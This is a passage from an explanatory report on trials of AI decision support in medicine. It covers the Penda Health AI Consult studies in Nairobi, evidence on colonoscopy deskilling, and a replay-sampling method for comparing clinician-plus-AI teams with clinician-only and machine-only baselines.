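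When Penda tried running the check only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, clinicians had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The team had to raise the threshold for red alerts about incomplete histories, because there were so many that clinicians might have started to ignore them.

The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Within each clinic, clinicians were assigned essentially at random to work with or without AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. Since the panel saw only the notes, some of this improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. OpenAI funded the study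 and helped to analyse it.

The tool had little effect on behaviour in the first month. Clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as the control group, for whom the software logged alerts without showing them. Penda then coached the clinicians and told each how they compared with their peers. The number of unresolved alerts fell, and the benefit grew. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool, because the share of their visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

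Patients' own reports were less conclusive. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

A second trial in the same network therefore made patients' health its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed data from 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups had seen very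 different numbers of patients at some clinics. The best estimate is that the tool led to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

The notes improved again. Reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for both. Patients didn't clearly benefit, for several possible reasons. About 98% of them avoided treatment failure without the tool, which left little room for improvement within two weeks, and some benefits might appear only later. Penda already audits its clinicians' work, and some of the control group may have learned from the tool during the first study, which had ended only four days earlier. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

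A trial of this size can also miss rare but important successes, because one such case hardly changes an average over thousands of cases of cough and fever. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinician named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her catch a child's illness that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

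The trial also suggests that clinicians often failed to make full use of good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

These figures resemble the knee radiologists' mistaken overrides, but they don't show a full reliance pattern. Safe advice is not always best, and a clinician may have known something that wasn't in the notes, such as that the patient couldn't afford another test. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had pushed hard for its use in the first study.

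The tool may cover its running costs even without a proven health benefit. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

### Skills after months of use

Researchers can learn little from a trial of a few months about how working with a machine changes the clinician. They have studied this most closely in colonoscopy, where a program marks possible growths on the live video. An adenoma is a growth that can become cancerous, and doctors judge a colonoscopy service partly by its adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

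In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who are used to the program perform without it. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 Polish endoscopists performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the detection rate fell by 6 points (1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study could not establish that AI caused the fall. It had no group of doctors who never used AI, so changes in patients, workload or anything else over those months could have contributed. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues call the work hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real.

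The critics mostly disagreed about what such a loss would mean. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call the loss skill reallocation. A doctor whose program reliably spots growths may spend less effort scanning each frame and more exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to remove. They think this is harmless unless the program fails and nobody can take over. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI and schedule regular practice with it switched off.

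In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried. They cited research in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when AI was on, as if they were waiting for its markers. Waiting would be dangerous in the case of serrated lesions, flat growths that they said AI had not helped doctors find. They also feared that trainees might never learn to search properly.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says that a biased program could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it well. The expert was responding to the argument that clinicians' unaided skill hardly matters if the program is always on and clinician and program together find more growths.

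Newer evidence is more reassuring. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers behind the Polish study, also took part in a Norwegian trial with 5,013 colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm:

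| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate of finding growths was higher afterwards than at the start, but the three doctors who had found growths most often from the beginning performed a larger share of the later examinations. When the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the rise almost disappeared (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). The experienced doctors' rates didn't change significantly. For all 13 doctors, the odds ratio for finding a growth after AI compared with before was 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11), whereas the Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

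The two studies counted different growths, so the comparison is rough. The Norwegian doctors also went through the trial's phases in a fixed order, with no AI-free comparison group. The less experienced ones had about two years of practice during the trial, which may have improved their results enough to hide a small loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, describes a further study by Okumura and colleagues as a "reassuring signal". A serious general loss of skill now looks less likely than it did in 2025, but none of this evidence covers doctors who trained with AI from their first day.

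### The missing machine-only arm

None of the trials in cancer clinics, breast screening or Nairobi had a group of patients for whom the machine decided alone, so they can show augmentation, as MASAI does, but not synergy. The Swedish radiologists reached a sensitivity of 80.5% with the program, and the trial's results would look the same whether they had improved on a program that would have reached 75% alone at the same specificity or held back one that would have reached 85%. The German calculation for examinations tagged as normal is a partial exception, since it estimates what the program would have achieved without radiologists on about 57% of the work.

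*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which a program screened 900 people with diabetes for eye damage, without a specialist checking its answers. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, but the trial's main result doesn't show whether a specialist working with the program would have done better.

Some of these gaps are unavoidable. A program that marks growths can't steer a colonoscope, and a hospital may not be allowed to treat patients on a language model's advice alone. But researchers can often obtain the missing judgement without acting on it. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) recorded health workers' unaided plans as one baseline at two Nigerian clinics. A health worker drafted a plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. Doctors at the clinic, who examined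 and treated the same patients, assessed the plans without knowing which ones involved AI help, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

This design compares the health worker alone with the team on the same patients, but a worker who expects feedback may take less care over the draft than one working alone. Asking the model to write its own plan for each patient would add the second baseline, the model alone.

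### Replaying a sample of cases

Collecting both baselines for every patient would be expensive, because clinicians would have to do much of their work twice. In the same paper as their reanalysis of six reader-study settings, Khosravi and Huo propose collecting them for a sample. The clinic runs the team as usual and later has a clinician alone, or the machine alone, judge some of the cases again. Khosravi and Huo call each of these repeat judgments a replay.

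Every case gets two probabilities, one for each kind of replay, and chance decides which replays take place. The rule for setting these probabilities is to replay more often where the missing result is hard to predict, where the team's lead over that baseline is hard to establish, and where a replay is cheap:

probability of a replay = √( w × s / (b × d² × c) )

- s is the average squared error when one tries to predict the missing result from what is already known about the case.
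- c is the cost of the replay.
- d is how far the team's average lead over this baseline exceeds the lead that the hospital requires.
- w is the weight on this comparison. The weights for the two baselines add up to 1, and the method chooses them so that the harder comparison becomes as easy as the budget allows.
- b is a number that keeps the total cost within the budget.

The probability can't exceed 1 and never falls below a small minimum, so every case has some chance of a replay. Because of the square root, a case with four times the squared error gets a replay twice as often, and one that costs four times as much gets a replay half as often, all else being equal.

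The hospital has to get the values of s and d from a small pilot, in which it runs the team, the clinician alone and the machine alone on the same cases. It also uses the pilot to predict each missing result, and replays then correct those predictions.

Suppose the team gets a case right, scoring 1, and the pilot predicts an average score of 0.7 for an unaided clinician, so the estimated gain is 0.3. The case has a 20% chance of being replayed. If it is replayed, the hospital multiplies the correction by five, because the case also represents four similar cases that were not replayed. If the unaided clinician also gets it right, the prediction was 0.3 too low, and the estimated gain becomes 0.3 − 5 × 0.3 = −1.2. The estimate for a single case can be far off, but the average over many such cases is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−1.2) = 0, which is the true gain.

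The hospital concludes that the team beats both baselines only if the lower confidence limit for each gain is above the required lead. A bad pilot makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. In simulations where one comparison was much harder than the other, the new method correctly identified a successful team 77% of the time. A standard sampling method with the same budget, which doesn't take into account how close each comparison is, did so 65% of the time. When the two comparisons were equally hard, the new method's rate was lower than the standard method's, at 39% against 44%.

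Khosravi and Huo have tested the method only on simulated data and a modified version of the chest X-ray experiment, not in a working clinic. In screening, the program's scores are already on file, so the machine's half would cost almost nothing and the budget could go to radiologists. A test there would need a score threshold at which the program alone would recall a woman, and enough follow-up to know who had cancer.

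Primary care is harder to study with replays. Experts could rate a plan that a Nairobi clinician or GPT-4o wrote alone, but they couldn't learn whether the patient would have recovered under it. Replays can therefore test judgements that can be checked later, but measuring how a machine's decisions affect health still requires a trial that puts those decisions into practice.

A replay also measures a clinician's current unaided skill. If years of using the program have weakened that skill, the team's lead over her will look larger than it would have when the program arrived. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same concern about the control groups in randomised trials. Current skill is the right baseline for a hospital deciding whether to switch the program off. To find out whether the program has improved care, the hospital also needs records from before it arrived.
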